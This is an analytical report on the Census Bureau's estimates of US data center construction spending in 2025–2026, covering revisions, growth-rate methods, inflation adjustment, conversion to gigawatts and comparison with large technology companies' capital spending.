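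The Census Bureau's 2002 paper *A Comparison of the Value of Construction Put in Place Series*, by Tamara Cole, checked the bureau's office construction figures against two other surveys. The capital spending survey gave $43.2 billion for 1998, 2.4% more than the construction series' $42.2 billion. The Economic Census, which surveys contractors, gave $47.6 billion for 1997, 38.7% more than the construction series. Some of that gap arose because contractors chose the building type themselves and, unlike the bureau, might count an office at a factory as an office. Neither comparison is a good guide to the accuracy of data center figures in 2026, when response rates are much lower and the buildings are very different.

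### Which claims the figure can bear

The figure is reliable enough to show that data center construction has grown a great deal. If data centers have the average imputation rate, owners' reports account for about $19 billion of the $84.95 billion, after adjustments, and imputation accounts for the other $66 billion. For true spending to have stayed at $49 billion in the year to August 2026, the imputed part would have to be more than twice as large as it should be. The error would also have to be new, because an error of the same proportion in both years would not affect the growth rate. This is very hard to believe, but the true growth rate could plausibly be 60% or 85%.

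The estimate can also support the claim that builders now do more work on data centers than on all other private offices. Even if the October rate that Peck reported for data centers were a third lower, it would still be well above the rate for other offices.

The dollar level deserves more caution because the undercoverage adjustment alone contributes $17 billion. It is fair to describe August's pace as "about $85 billion a year, by the Census Bureau's estimate," but the figure is too uncertain to support an argument that would fail at $75 billion.

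A monthly rise or fall of 2% is very weak evidence of a real change in spending because it is less than half the average irregular movement. Even October's 8% gain over September could include considerable noise. The figure is also a poor guide to the exact month a boom slows, since the bureau may still be imputing work at sites where crews have stopped.

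## Checking growth rates and records against revisions

The Census Bureau first estimated August 2026 spending at an annual rate of $84.95 billion, then raised it to roughly $88 billion within about a month. The revision increased the growth from August 2025 from 73% to about 79%. The bureau has recently made revisions of this size to several months of data center spending, so growth rates and records can depend on which release they came from.

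### How to check a growth rate

1. Note the date on which the bureau published the figure.
2. Take both months from the same release. The simplest way is to download the bureau's private construction file once and use nothing else.
3. Divide the later month by the earlier one and subtract 1.
4. Repeat the calculation when the next release comes out.

For August, step 3 gives $84.95 billion ÷ $49.05 billion − 1, or 73.2%. That matches the rate in EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026).

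People skip step 2, usually because they have an old article to hand. Electrical Marketing's *July Value of New Construction Down -2.8% Year-Over-Year to $2,140.5 Billion* (2025) gave $41.2 billion for data centers in July 2025. (The article describes this as the value "through July," but it must be July's annual rate.) A year later, Axios reported more than $75 billion for July 2026. Those two figures imply growth of 82%, but Axios reported a rise of nearly 60%. By then the bureau had raised its July 2025 estimate to about $47 billion, so more than 20 points of the 82% come from the revision.

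It is just as easy to overstate growth over two months by comparing a new figure with a first estimate. October's $105.2 billion is 24% above August's first estimate, but the bureau's data showed monthly increases of 8.6% in September and 8% in October, which compound to only 17%.

A careful statement includes the release date, as in "Data center construction ran at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 94% from a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau's first estimate, released December 1." Keeping a dated copy of the file also helps, since the next release will change some of its numbers.

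### How far the first estimates have moved

Each monthly release normally revises the figures for the previous two months, so the November 2 and December 1 releases were due to revise August's. After those two revisions, a month's figure usually does not change until the annual revision. For example, private office spending for September 2025 was $90.0 billion in both the February and March 2026 releases.

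Releases can be delayed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026) came out on February 27 and also contained the first estimates for November. Those estimates already included the late reports and corrections that the bureau normally adds in the first revision, so they aren't quite comparable with other months' first estimates.

The Census Bureau's November press release makes it possible to work out August's revised figure. Private office spending, including data centers, was $7.5 billion higher in September than in August. Obando reported that data center spending rose 8.6% that month. If data centers accounted for the whole $7.5 billion, then:

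revised August rate = $7.5 billion ÷ 0.086 = about $88 billion

A separate calculation gives a similar result. Private office spending rose by $30.5 billion between May and September, while data center spending grew by about 47%. If data centers accounted for the whole increase, their spending rose from $65 billion to $95.5 billion. Subtracting September's $7.5 billion increase leaves $88 billion for August. Both calculations assume that spending on other offices hardly changed, and a small change there could move the result by a few billion dollars.

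The December release may have revised August's rate up again, though not by much. In Peck's article, Anirban Basu, chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, said spending had risen at least 8% in each of the past five months. October's rate and its 8% rise imply about $97.4 billion for September, and a September rise of at least 8% means August can't be much above $90 billion.

The table gives first and revised estimates for months whose first figure appeared in press reports or can be calculated from a reported growth rate. Construction Owners' *Data Center Spending’s Modest Impact* (2026) reported the December rate, and Contractor's *Data Center Investments Boost Nonresidential Construction Despite Private Sector Decline* reported the April rate. Amounts marked "about" are calculated, and the bureau's file has the exact values.

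| Month | First estimate | Revised estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $45 billion | about $54 billion | +20% |
| January 2026 | about $47 billion | about $55.5 billion | +18% |
| April 2026 | $50.7 billion | between $55.5 billion and $65 billion | +9% to +28% |
| June 2026 | about $68 billion | about $72 billion | +6% |
| July 2026 | more than $75 billion | about $80 billion | +6% |
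| August 2026 | $84.95 billion | about $88 billion to $90 billion | +4% to +6% |
| September 2026 | about $95 billion | about $97 billion | +2% |
| October 2026 | $105.2 billion | due January 4, 2027 | |

The revised January figure is based on EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026), which put October's rate $49.7 billion above "the start of 2026," presumably January. Spending rose every month from December to October, so December's figure must be a little lower than January's, and April's must be between January's and May's.

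The table's first estimate for January is December's rate, which the bureau had by then raised slightly, plus the 2.3% monthly rise reported in Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026). The first estimate for June adds a reported year-over-year rise of 46% to the June 2025 rate, which is assumed to be close to the $47 billion implied for July 2025. The revised June and July figures come from subtracting the monthly changes in private office spending from September's total.

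Every revision in the table is upward. The smaller ones, from June on, are ordinary monthly revisions based on late reports, but they are still large by the bureau's standards. Estimates for private construction as a whole change by an average of 0.75%, up or down, between the first estimate and the first revision, while August's data center figure changed by almost 4%.

Judging by past revisions, October's $105.2 billion is more likely to be too low than too high. But those revisions cover only a few months of very fast growth, and there is no reason to expect upward revisions to continue once growth slows.

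### The 2026 annual revision

The much larger changes to December, January and April came mostly from the annual revision, which the bureau published on July 1 with the May 2026 data. The bureau revised unadjusted figures back to January 2024 and seasonally adjusted figures back to January 2019, according to *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026) by ACEC, a trade association of engineering firms.

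The two dates differ because seasonal factors depend on several years of data. New values for 2024 and 2025 change the estimate of a normal January or July, which changes the adjusted figures for earlier years. The U.S. Census Bureau chose five extra years because its research found this span makes the adjusted series more reliable. The annual rate for a month in 2021 can therefore change even if the bureau's estimate of the work done that month has not.

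Annual revisions normally arrive with the May data, so the next one should come in the summer of 2027. It will probably change the figures for August 2025 and August 2026, and therefore the 73% growth rate between them.

The effect of the 2026 revision is easiest to see in a month that had already settled. These are the bureau's annual rates for private construction in September 2025, as published before and after it:

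| Category | February 2026 release | November 2026 release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices, including data centers | $90.0 billion | $104.4 billion | +16% |
| Power | $140.6 billion | $153.1 billion | +9% |
| Manufacturing | $214.3 billion | $203.7 billion | −5% |
| All private nonresidential | $740.8 billion | $773.1 billion | +4% |

Most of the $14 billion that the revision added to office construction was probably for data centers, since it raised their annual spending rate for October 2025 from just over $42 billion to about $54 billion. Data center spending had appeared to grow around 30% a year through April 2026, but it had started from a higher level than the earlier figures showed.

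Comparisons between data centers and the rest of construction also need both figures from one release, because other categories can be revised in the opposite direction. Electrical Marketing's *Total Construction in May Stays Steady at $2,210.2 Billion* (2026) gave the first estimate of all construction in May. By November, the bureau had cut that total to $2,168.4 billion because it had lowered its May estimate of private housing spending from $930.2 billion to $874.7 billion. Estimates of home improvements often cause such swings, according to AGC's *Construction spending edges up in April; ConstructConnect reports growth in year-to-date starts* (2026). Dividing a current data center figure by May's first total would give a share that is too small.

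### When data centers passed offices

In March 2026, Building Design+Construction reported that data center spending had passed office spending for the first time in December 2025. NCCER's *Private Construction Spending Patterns* (2026), a fact sheet from a construction training organization, gives the same month. But in Peck's chart, which uses the data released on December 1, 2026, data center spending passes office spending in April 2025.

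The March reports were correct based on the data available at the time. The annual revision then raised data center spending for 2025 enough to change the date when it passed office spending. According to the figures published in December 2026, that happened in April 2025.

The earlier date was never secure. NCCER's fact sheet lists December spending as "$37.1B" for data centers and "$35.8B" for general offices. Both amounts are almost certainly ten times too large, because the scale on the sheet's monthly spending chart stops at $7 billion. The corrected amounts are $3.71 billion and $3.58 billion, a gap of less than 4%, which is much smaller than the later revision of about 20% to that month's data center spending.

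The annual revision moved another record even further. After the April 2026 data, Basu dated the peak in private nonresidential construction to December 2023. Two months later, Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) put the peak in April 2025, at an annual rate of $806.1 billion, and reported 0.1% growth in private nonresidential spending for June. By the November release, June's growth figure had risen to 1.3%.

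The data center record is safe from revisions because spending has risen for eleven months in a row and October's rate is nearly double the rate a year earlier. Since each new month sets a record, the records are not very informative, especially as the dollar amounts include higher prices. Spending is at a record level, but its increase over the year to October was only the third largest since 2014, according to EconoTimes.

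### Which growth rate to use

The same boom can be described as growth of 8%, 73% or 217%:

| Method | Period | Calculation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a month | September to October 2026 | $105.2 billion ÷ $97.4 billion − 1 | 8% |
| Over a year | August 2025 to August 2026 | $84.95 billion ÷ $49.05 billion − 1 | 73% |
| Compounded to a year | May to September 2026 | 1.469^(12 ÷ 4) − 1 | 217% |

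Year-over-year growth is the best default measure. It compares the same season in both years, so it works even with unadjusted figures, and one month's noise is small next to a change of 73%. But it reacts slowly. If spending stayed at October's $105.2 billion, the figure for January 2027 would still be about 90% above January 2026, three months after growth had stopped.

**Growth over a month** shows a change of pace sooner but is much noisier, as the average irregular movement of 4.4% suggests. It also compares a first estimate with a month that the bureau has already revised once. When revisions are mostly upward, the first estimate tends to be too low, which understates growth. September's 8.6% was calculated from a rate of about $95 billion, which the bureau has since raised to about $97 billion. Several months together are better evidence than one, and five consecutive increases of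 8% or more are very hard to explain as noise.

**Compounded growth** follows this formula:

compounded growth = (last month ÷ first month)^(12 ÷ number of months between them) − 1

The 217% figure from Associated Builders and Contractors is the annualized growth rate from May to September. Such a rate is properly used to compare recent growth with growth over a full year. It is well above October's 94% year-over-year growth, which shows that spending sped up sharply after the spring.

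The 217% figure is misleading if read as growth that has already happened, because spending has not tripled in a year. To grow by 217%, data center construction would have to reach an annual rate of about $300 billion by September 2027. For comparison, all private nonresidential construction ran at $791 billion in September 2026.

The method also magnifies errors because, with four months of data, the formula cubes the ratio. Raising May's figure by just 3% would cut the annualized rate from 217% to about 190%. The choice of starting month matters even more. May came just before the fastest growth, and the same calculation from January to October gives about 135%. "Up about 47% in four months" describes the same growth as the 217% without projecting it forward.

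When spending is accelerating, year-to-date growth understates the current pace because it includes the slower earlier months. In the Census Bureau's November release, private office spending for the first nine months of 2026 was 17.6% above the same months of 2025, while September alone was up 39.5%. The nine-month figure is still the better measure of how much more work builders have done this year.

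## Separating higher prices from more building

The Census Bureau reports construction spending in current dollars, using prices from the month when crews did the work. If prices rise 5% and builders do the same amount of work, reported spending rises 5%. Prices for new buildings rose by roughly that much in the year to August 2026. Adjusting for that increase lowers the growth in data center construction from 73% to about 65%.

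### The method for data centers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes producer price indexes, which track the prices that American producers receive. Its indexes for new nonresidential buildings cover warehouses, schools, offices, industrial buildings and health care buildings, but not data centers.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates the country's economic output, therefore needs a substitute price index. In its September 2025 annual update, BEA (2025) separated data centers from other offices and began adjusting data center spending for price changes with a new index that gives equal weight to BLS's prices for industrial buildings and warehouses. It kept the office index for other offices. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists new price measures for investment advice, legal services and software but none for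 data centers, so the method has apparently not changed.

Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) applies the same method to the Census Bureau's figures. Anyone with a spreadsheet can do it too:

1. Take the spending for both months from the same Census release.
2. Download BLS's indexes for new industrial buildings (WPU801104) and new warehouses (WPU801101).
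3. Pick a base period. Divide each index by its own value in that period and multiply by 100.
4. Average the two results for each month.
5. Divide each month's spending by that month's average, and multiply by 100.
6. Calculate growth from the adjusted amounts.

BLS set the industrial index to 100 in June 2007 and the warehouse index to 100 in December 2004, so their levels aren't comparable. BLS's *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) put the industrial index at 194.9 for August 2025, and BLS put the warehouse index at 234.4. Skipping step 3 and averaging those raw numbers would give warehouses more than half the weight.

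The choice of base period changes the dollar amounts but hardly affects growth. Our World in Data uses the 2021 average as its base, so its amounts are in 2021 dollars.

### How much of the 73% remains

July is a better month than August for comparing building prices. BLS prices a model building part by part, using material and installation costs that an estimating firm updates once a quarter. In *Construction Briefs Dec 2026*, the construction analyst Ed Zarenski (2026) lists the update months as January, April, July and October, and finds that 80% to 90% of a quarter's price change usually appears in the update month. He advises against reading these indexes month by month.

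BLS's *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows, for example, that the price index for electrical contractors rose 9.1 points, from 171.6 in August 2025 to 180.7 in July 2026. The changes in the four update months add up to 9.4 points, and the index barely moved in the other months. An August index therefore leaves out most of the change in prices since July.

AGC (2026) lists how much BLS's building prices had risen by July 2026, both over twelve months and since February 2020. That is enough to do the whole calculation with February 2020 as the base:

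| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warehouses, July (February 2020 = 100) | 144.4 | 150.2 | +4.0% |
| New industrial buildings, July | 141.6 | 149.1 | +5.3% |
| Average of the two | 143.0 | 149.7 | +4.6% |
| Data center spending, August, current dollars | $49.05 billion | $84.95 billion | +73.2% |
| Data center spending, August, February 2020 dollars | $34.3 billion | $56.8 billion | +65.5% |

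August's annual rate of $85 billion thus paid for about as much building as $57 billion would have bought just before the pandemic.

After adjusting for 4.6% inflation, the 73.2% increase is 65.5% (1.732 ÷ 1.046 = 1.655). The calculation uses division because inflation applies to the whole of the later amount. Subtracting 4.6 from 73.2 gives 68.6%, which is three points too high, though subtraction is close enough when growth is only a few percent.

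Using July's prices for August adds a little uncertainty. The industrial index fell 0.5% between July and August 2025, so if it stayed level between the same months of 2026, it rose 5.9% from August to August instead of 5.3%. Even if both indexes had risen 6%, building would have grown 63%, so "about 65%" is a fair summary.

August's revised rate of about $88 billion is 79% above a year earlier, or about 71% after the same inflation adjustment. For October, 5% inflation would reduce the 94% growth to about 85%. But October is a month when price data are updated, and Zarenski expects the updates to be upward, so growth after inflation could be a few points lower.

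Inflation matters much more over longer periods. Our World in Data found that, after adjusting for prices, spending in January 2026 was roughly 16 times its early 2014 level. In current dollars, the first estimate for January 2026 was about 29 times the January 2014 rate, which implies that building prices rose by around 80% in between. With the same adjustment, October's rate would be about 35 times the January 2014 rate, compared with 64 times in current dollars.

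The dollar amounts in Our World in Data's series are much smaller than the annual rates in the news because they cover one month's work at 2021 prices. The amount for January 2026, for example, is just over $2.4 billion.

### Can warehouses and factories stand in for data centers?

A warehouse is mostly floor, walls and roof, but electrical and mechanical systems make up 76% to 81% of a data center's cost in Turner & Townsend's breakdown. BEA's index could therefore be tracking the wrong costs.

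One way to check is to build an index from the trades that do this work. BLS has separate price indexes for electrical contractors and for plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors on nonresidential buildings. Prices rose 5.3% for the electrical contractors and 3.7% for the others in the year to July 2026. Suppose we apply those increases to Turner & Townsend's electrical and mechanical shares, and BEA's 4.6% to everything else. For an air-cooled data center:

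0.54 × 5.3% + 0.22 × 3.7% + 0.24 × 4.6% = 4.8%

The result for a liquid-cooled one is 4.6%. Reweighting for the trades makes almost no difference.

BLS's contractor indexes reflect ordinary buildings, however, so they could miss a jump in the price of equipment that data centers use in large quantities, such as transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that distribute power and cut it off). These prices are probably rising. In its newsletter for August 10–14, AGC (2026) cited a survey in which service-sector firms, including builders, reported higher prices for both in July and a shortage of switchgear. The survey doesn't measure how much prices rose.

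The metals in this equipment have become much more expensive. AGC's *Construction Input Costs Climb 8.9% Between August 2025 And August 2026* (2026) reports increases of 20.9% for copper and brass shapes, 23.4% for steel mill products and 27.3% for aluminum shapes. Construction Owners' *Construction Material Costs Heat Up Again* also singles out copper and electrical components as the strongest drivers of costs. Labor has risen far less. Average hourly earnings in construction, for workers who aren't supervisors, were up 5.0% in the year to August. (Electricians may have done better than the average, especially near large data center sites.)

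Adjusting the Census figure by the 8.9% rise in input costs would be misleading, because the input index measures what contractors pay for supplies, while the Census figure measures what owners pay for buildings. The index also leaves out labor, imports and the contractor's margin. Many contractors have already agreed on a price with the owner and can't pass on a rise in copper prices until the next bid. In September, Zarenski expected building prices to catch up with input costs over at least the next three to six months. Some of the 2026 rise in material prices will therefore show up in spending after August.

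The table shows how much growth remains with different price measures. The last row is a deliberately harsh assumption.

| Price measure | Price increase | Growth in building, August 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BEA's method | 4.6% | 65% |
| Trades, weighted for data centers | 4.6% to 4.8% | 65% |
| Zarenski's forecast for nonresidential buildings in 2026 | 5.2% | 65% |
| New office buildings | 6.0% | 63% |
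| Inputs to new nonresidential construction | 8.9% | 59% |
| Half the cost is equipment that rose 20%, and the rest rose 5% | 12.5% | 54% |

Data center construction costs have risen 21% since 2024, according to Cushman & Wakefield's guide. If that increase took two years, costs rose 10% a year, which would leave growth of 57% after adjusting for costs. But part of the 21% may reflect more elaborate buildings, and a price index should exclude that part.

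BEA's method probably understates inflation for data centers. Apart from the equipment, the most likely reason is contractors' margins. BLS collects margins from firms that build warehouses and factories, and factory construction has been shrinking. Zarenski notes that margins rise quickly when the volume of work rises, so the few firms able to build a billion-dollar data center can presumably charge more than they could a year ago. BEA's index would miss that increase, and the extra profit would appear as extra building in the adjusted series. Nobody has measured this effect, but prices would have had to rise 73% in a year to account for all the growth in spending.

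### Cost per square foot

Cost per square foot has risen much faster than any of these price indexes. In *January 2026 Data Center Report*, Michael Guckes and Devin Bell (2026), economists at the construction-project tracker ConstructConnect, put the average at $960 for data centers that broke ground in the 12 months to November 2025, up from $534 a year earlier. The average cost of a project rose from $374 million to $597 million, even though average floor area fell from 660,000 to 623,000 square feet.

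The cost per square foot rose by 80%. But BLS's prices for new industrial buildings were on average only 1.3% higher in 2025 than in 2024, and its prices for warehouses were 0.5% higher. Inflation can explain only a small part of the increase.

Most of the increase probably comes from the electrical and cooling equipment that goes into the buildings. AI servers use far more electricity per square foot than older ones, so each square foot needs more switchgear, backup power and cooling. Suppose two data centers each have 100,000 square feet and a $20 million structure, and electrical and cooling systems cost $10 million per megawatt in both. The one designed for more power would cost more per square foot, even though prices are the same.

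| | Older design | Denser design |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 5 megawatts | 10 megawatts |
| Structure | $20 million | $20 million |
| Electrical and cooling systems | $50 million | $100 million |
| Total | $70 million | $120 million |
| Cost per square foot | $700 | $1,200 |
| Cost per megawatt | $14 million | $12 million |

The denser building costs 71% more per square foot even though every price is the same, and it costs less per megawatt. A good price index treats the extra switchgear as more construction. Cost per square foot is a bad measure for adjusting the Census figure because it would treat that switchgear as inflation.

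ConstructConnect's *September 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) gives an average of $818.20 per square foot for January to July 2026 and describes it as 57% above the comparable 2025 figure. That implies about $521 for 2025, far below the $960 in the January report. Comparing the new average with that $960 seems to show a fall.

The two reports seem to calculate average cost per square foot differently. In January, dividing the average cost by the average floor area gives $958, which matches the published $960. In September, the average project cost $1.06 billion and had 701,000 square feet, or $1,512 per square foot. The published $818.20 is probably the average of each project's cost per square foot, which gives small, cheap projects the same weight as giant ones. Individual projects ranged from under $300 to over $2,200 per square foot.

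The simple average of projects' costs per square foot can differ widely from their combined cost per square foot. For example, if one project has 100,000 square feet at $300 per square foot and another has 1 million at $1,500, the simple average is $900. But together the projects cost $1.53 billion for 1.1 million square feet, or $1,391 per square foot.

On the January basis, the cost per square foot has risen from about $960 to about $1,510, though a few very large projects can move the average. Comparing $960 with $818 would wrongly suggest that the cost fell.

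### From dollars to gigawatts

The industry states a data center's size as the electric power it can supply, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). Converting the Census figure into capacity takes one division:

capacity per year = annual rate of spending ÷ building cost per megawatt

The Census figure excludes servers and chips, so the building cost per megawatt must exclude them too. For illustration, August's annual pace of $84.95 billion would pay for about 8.5 gigawatts of data center buildings a year at $10 million a megawatt, or about 5.7 gigawatts at $15 million.

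The most damaging mistake is to divide construction spending by the full cost of a gigawatt, including chips. Data center construction was only 23% of the campus budget used earlier, so this would give less than a quarter of the correct number of gigawatts.

Turner & Townsend's cost model covers less than the Census Bureau's definition of construction spending. The campus budget comes to $2 billion under the model and $2.3 billion, or 15% more, under the Census definition. With the same 15% adjustment, a consultant's estimate of $12 million a megawatt would rise to $13.8 million, and August's $85 billion annual pace would pay for 6.2 gigawatts instead of 7.1.

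The Census estimate is also uncertain. If the undercoverage adjustment should be 5% instead of 25%, the range drops to between 4.8 and 7.1 gigawatts.

Capacity under construction may also have grown by less than the 65% rise in inflation-adjusted spending. JLL adds 10% to its building cost for liquid cooling. If every new project had switched from air to liquid cooling over the year, with prices unchanged, the amount of construction per megawatt would have risen 10%, and capacity would have grown by only about 50%. The actual shift to liquid cooling was presumably smaller.

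### Comparing the result with counts of capacity

Counts of data center capacity usually cover either what is under construction on a given date or what opened during a year. Neither count should match the 5.7 to 8.5 gigawatt range, even if every number is right.

Consider a 100-megawatt data center that costs $12 million a megawatt, or $1.2 billion, and takes two years to build. It adds $600 million to the annual rate for as long as crews are at work. An annual rate of $84.95 billion would correspond to about 142 such projects, with a combined capacity of 14.2 gigawatts. In general:

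capacity under construction = annual rate × years to build ÷ building cost per gigawatt

| Building cost per megawatt | Capacity paid for in a year | Under construction, 18-month builds | Under construction, two-year builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8.5 gigawatts | 12.7 gigawatts | 17.0 gigawatts |
| $12 million | 7.1 gigawatts | 10.6 gigawatts | 14.2 gigawatts |
| $15 million | 5.7 gigawatts | 8.5 gigawatts | 11.3 gigawatts |

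A count of 12 gigawatts under construction would therefore fit August's spending well. Comparing that count with the 5.7 to 8.5 gigawatts would wrongly suggest that the Census Bureau was missing a third or more of the work.

Capacity that opened in the past year should be lower than either measure, because spending on it began when the boom was smaller. In August 2025, the annual rate was $49.05 billion. If projects take two years to build and the same range of costs applies, that rate implies 6.5 to 9.8 gigawatts were under construction, all due to open by August 2027. That averages 3.3 to 4.9 gigawatts a year, but less than half would have opened in the first year because construction was growing. So even if only 3 gigawatts opened in the year to August 2026, that would be consistent with spending of $85 billion.

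Counts also differ in what they include. Some cover only data centers built for lease and leave out those that technology companies build for themselves. Others include a whole campus as soon as work starts on any part of it. If crews have started on one of eight equal buildings at a one-gigawatt campus, this kind of count rises by 1,000 megawatts, even though the spending is for only 125 megawatts of capacity.

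A data center's size in megawatts can mean either all the power it draws from the grid or only the power supplied to its computers. A site that draws 130 megawatts might supply 100 to its computers and use the rest for cooling and other needs. Construction costs per megawatt often use the computers' 100 megawatts, while a utility would list the site at 130.

Tallies of data center capacity can differ greatly from the amount under construction. SemiAnalysis lists 61 gigawatts at sites that use prefabricated parts. Building all of it would cost at least $610 billion at $10 million a megawatt, or about seven years of spending at August's pace. Much of that capacity must therefore be already open, only planned, or outside the United States.

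## Comparing the figure with technology companies' capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, more than eight times August's $85 billion annual pace of US data center construction. Most of the gap exists because the companies' totals include servers, sites abroad and Amazon's warehouses. The rest is harder to explain, because under many reasonable assumptions the four companies' own construction in the United States exceeds the Census Bureau's figure for the whole country.

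### The plans for 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the companies' forecasts of their capital spending at three points in the year:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
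| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) has the same October total. Microsoft's planned spending fell by $5 billion that month because outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity.

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their total for the first nine months to more than $515 billion, so they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December to meet their plans.

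Companies define capital spending differently. Alphabet counts cash purchases of property and equipment, while Microsoft also includes some leases. According to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), the data firm FactSet estimated in July that the largest cloud companies would spend about $800 billion in 2026, including finance leases and customer prepayments.

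### How leases get in and out of the total

A technology company may count a rented data center as capital spending, depending on the type of lease. Accountants divide leases into finance leases, which resemble a purchase, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that its capital spending includes finance leases but excludes operating leases.

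Microsoft also said on the call that it was extending the estimated life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life is generally a finance lease, and 75% is a common cutoff. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so the same contract can now be an operating lease. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending plan to about $175 billion to reflect the change and said its expectations were otherwise the same, so the reduction does not mean less construction.

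In the quarter to June, Microsoft's capital spending was $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. Roughly a third of the total, or about $13.7 billion, was for long-lived assets. If all the leases were in that third, they made up around 40% of it.

Leases also affect timing. A company records the full value of a finance lease when it takes over the building, which may be a year or two after the construction work entered the Census figure.

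### The split between servers and buildings

Alphabet and Microsoft both say how much of their spending goes on equipment that wears out quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's investment in what it calls technical infrastructure was for servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of about six years. The other 35% was for data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. (Seven years is short for a building, so the 35% probably includes some of the equipment that powers and cools it.)

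Microsoft divides its spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived ones. The latest short-lived share was about three quarters, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report on Microsoft's October earnings call. A year earlier, the share was half, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026), an article by a Chinese financial news service.

| Company and quarter | Servers and other IT equipment | Data centers and other long-lived assets |
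|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July–September 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Microsoft, April–June 2026 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Microsoft, July–September 2026 | about 75% | about 25% |
| Alphabet, July–September 2026 | about 65% | about 35% |

These shares imply that Microsoft's spending on buildings fell 35% over the year, from $17.4 billion (half of about $34.8 billion) to $11.3 billion (a quarter of $45.2 billion). Its total capital spending grew 30%. Some of the drop must come from leases that no longer count. But Microsoft's processors also became more expensive, since the quarter's spending included higher memory and storage costs. A jump in a company's capital spending is therefore poor evidence that it is constructing more buildings.

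Fitzgerald's roundup has no such split for Amazon or Meta. The calculations below assume that their shares are between Microsoft's 25% and Alphabet's 35%.

### Alphabet, step by step

Alphabet is the best example because it publishes more of the necessary figures. It also builds most of its data centers itself, so leases complicate the comparison less.

The one difficult step is removing spending abroad, because Alphabet doesn't report its capital spending by country. Its annual report does, however, give the location of its long-lived assets. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026) shows that Alphabet's assets in the United States grew from $139.0 billion to $195.3 billion during 2025, and those abroad from $45.6 billion to $66.5 billion. The foreign assets accounted for 27% of the combined increase. This is a rough guide to the share of spending abroad, because the amounts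 are after depreciation and include servers and leased property.

| Step, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion | Published |
| Subtract offices and other assets (5%) | −$2.6 billion | Assumption |
| Subtract servers and networking (65% of the rest) | −$31.7 billion | Published share |
| Data centers worldwide | $17.1 billion | |
| Subtract data centers abroad (27%) | −$4.6 billion | Estimate from published assets |
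| Subtract land, power plants and other items outside the Census category (10% of the rest) | −$1.2 billion | Assumption |
| US data center construction | $11.2 billion | |

The amounts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Alphabet says technical infrastructure is the "vast majority" of its spending, which is why the second row shows 5%.

Alphabet's $11.2 billion a quarter is $45 billion a year. The revised Census estimates for July, August and September average an annual rate of about $89 billion, so Alphabet alone would account for half of all data center construction in the country. That is hard to believe, because Amazon spends more than Alphabet, and Microsoft and Meta spend nearly as much.

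Timing could explain part of it. A company may pay for transformers or chillers months before crews install them, which is when they enter the Census figure. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, lists Alphabet's capital spending by quarter:

| Quarter | Alphabet's capital spending |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $24.0 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $27.9 billion |
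| January–March 2026 | $35.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $44.9 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $51.4 billion |

If Alphabet pays for construction an average of six months before the work happens, the work done in the third quarter would correspond to the $35.7 billion it spent in the first. Applying the same steps to that amount gives $7.8 billion of US construction, or $31 billion at an annual rate, about a third of the national figure. That share is more plausible, but six months is probably too long for an average. Owners normally pay contractors for labor after the work is done, so only equipment payments and deposits would be made that early.

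### The bridge for all four companies

The same method works for the four companies together, but with more guesswork. The table applies two sets of assumptions to their third-quarter capital spending, one chosen to give a low estimate of US construction and the other a high one.

| Step, third quarter of 2026 | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | $210 billion | $210 billion | Published |
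| Subtract Amazon's spending outside AWS, its cloud business | −$28 billion | −$28 billion | Published |
| Subtract the other companies' offices and similar assets (5%) | −$7 billion | −$7 billion | Assumption |
| Subtract IT equipment (75% or 65%) | −$132 billion | −$114 billion | Published for two companies |
| Subtract spending abroad (40% or 27%) | −$18 billion | −$17 billion | Estimate for Alphabet, assumption for the rest |
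| Subtract leases, land, existing buildings and power plants (30% or 10%) | −$8 billion | −$4 billion | Mostly assumption |
| Allow for payments made ahead of the work (30% or none) | −$6 billion | none | Assumption |
| US data center construction by the four companies | $13 billion | $40 billion | |
| US data center construction by everyone, according to the Census Bureau | $22 billion | $22 billion | Published |

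(Each percentage applies to what remains after the steps above it, except the 5%, which applies to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta only. Amounts are rounded.)

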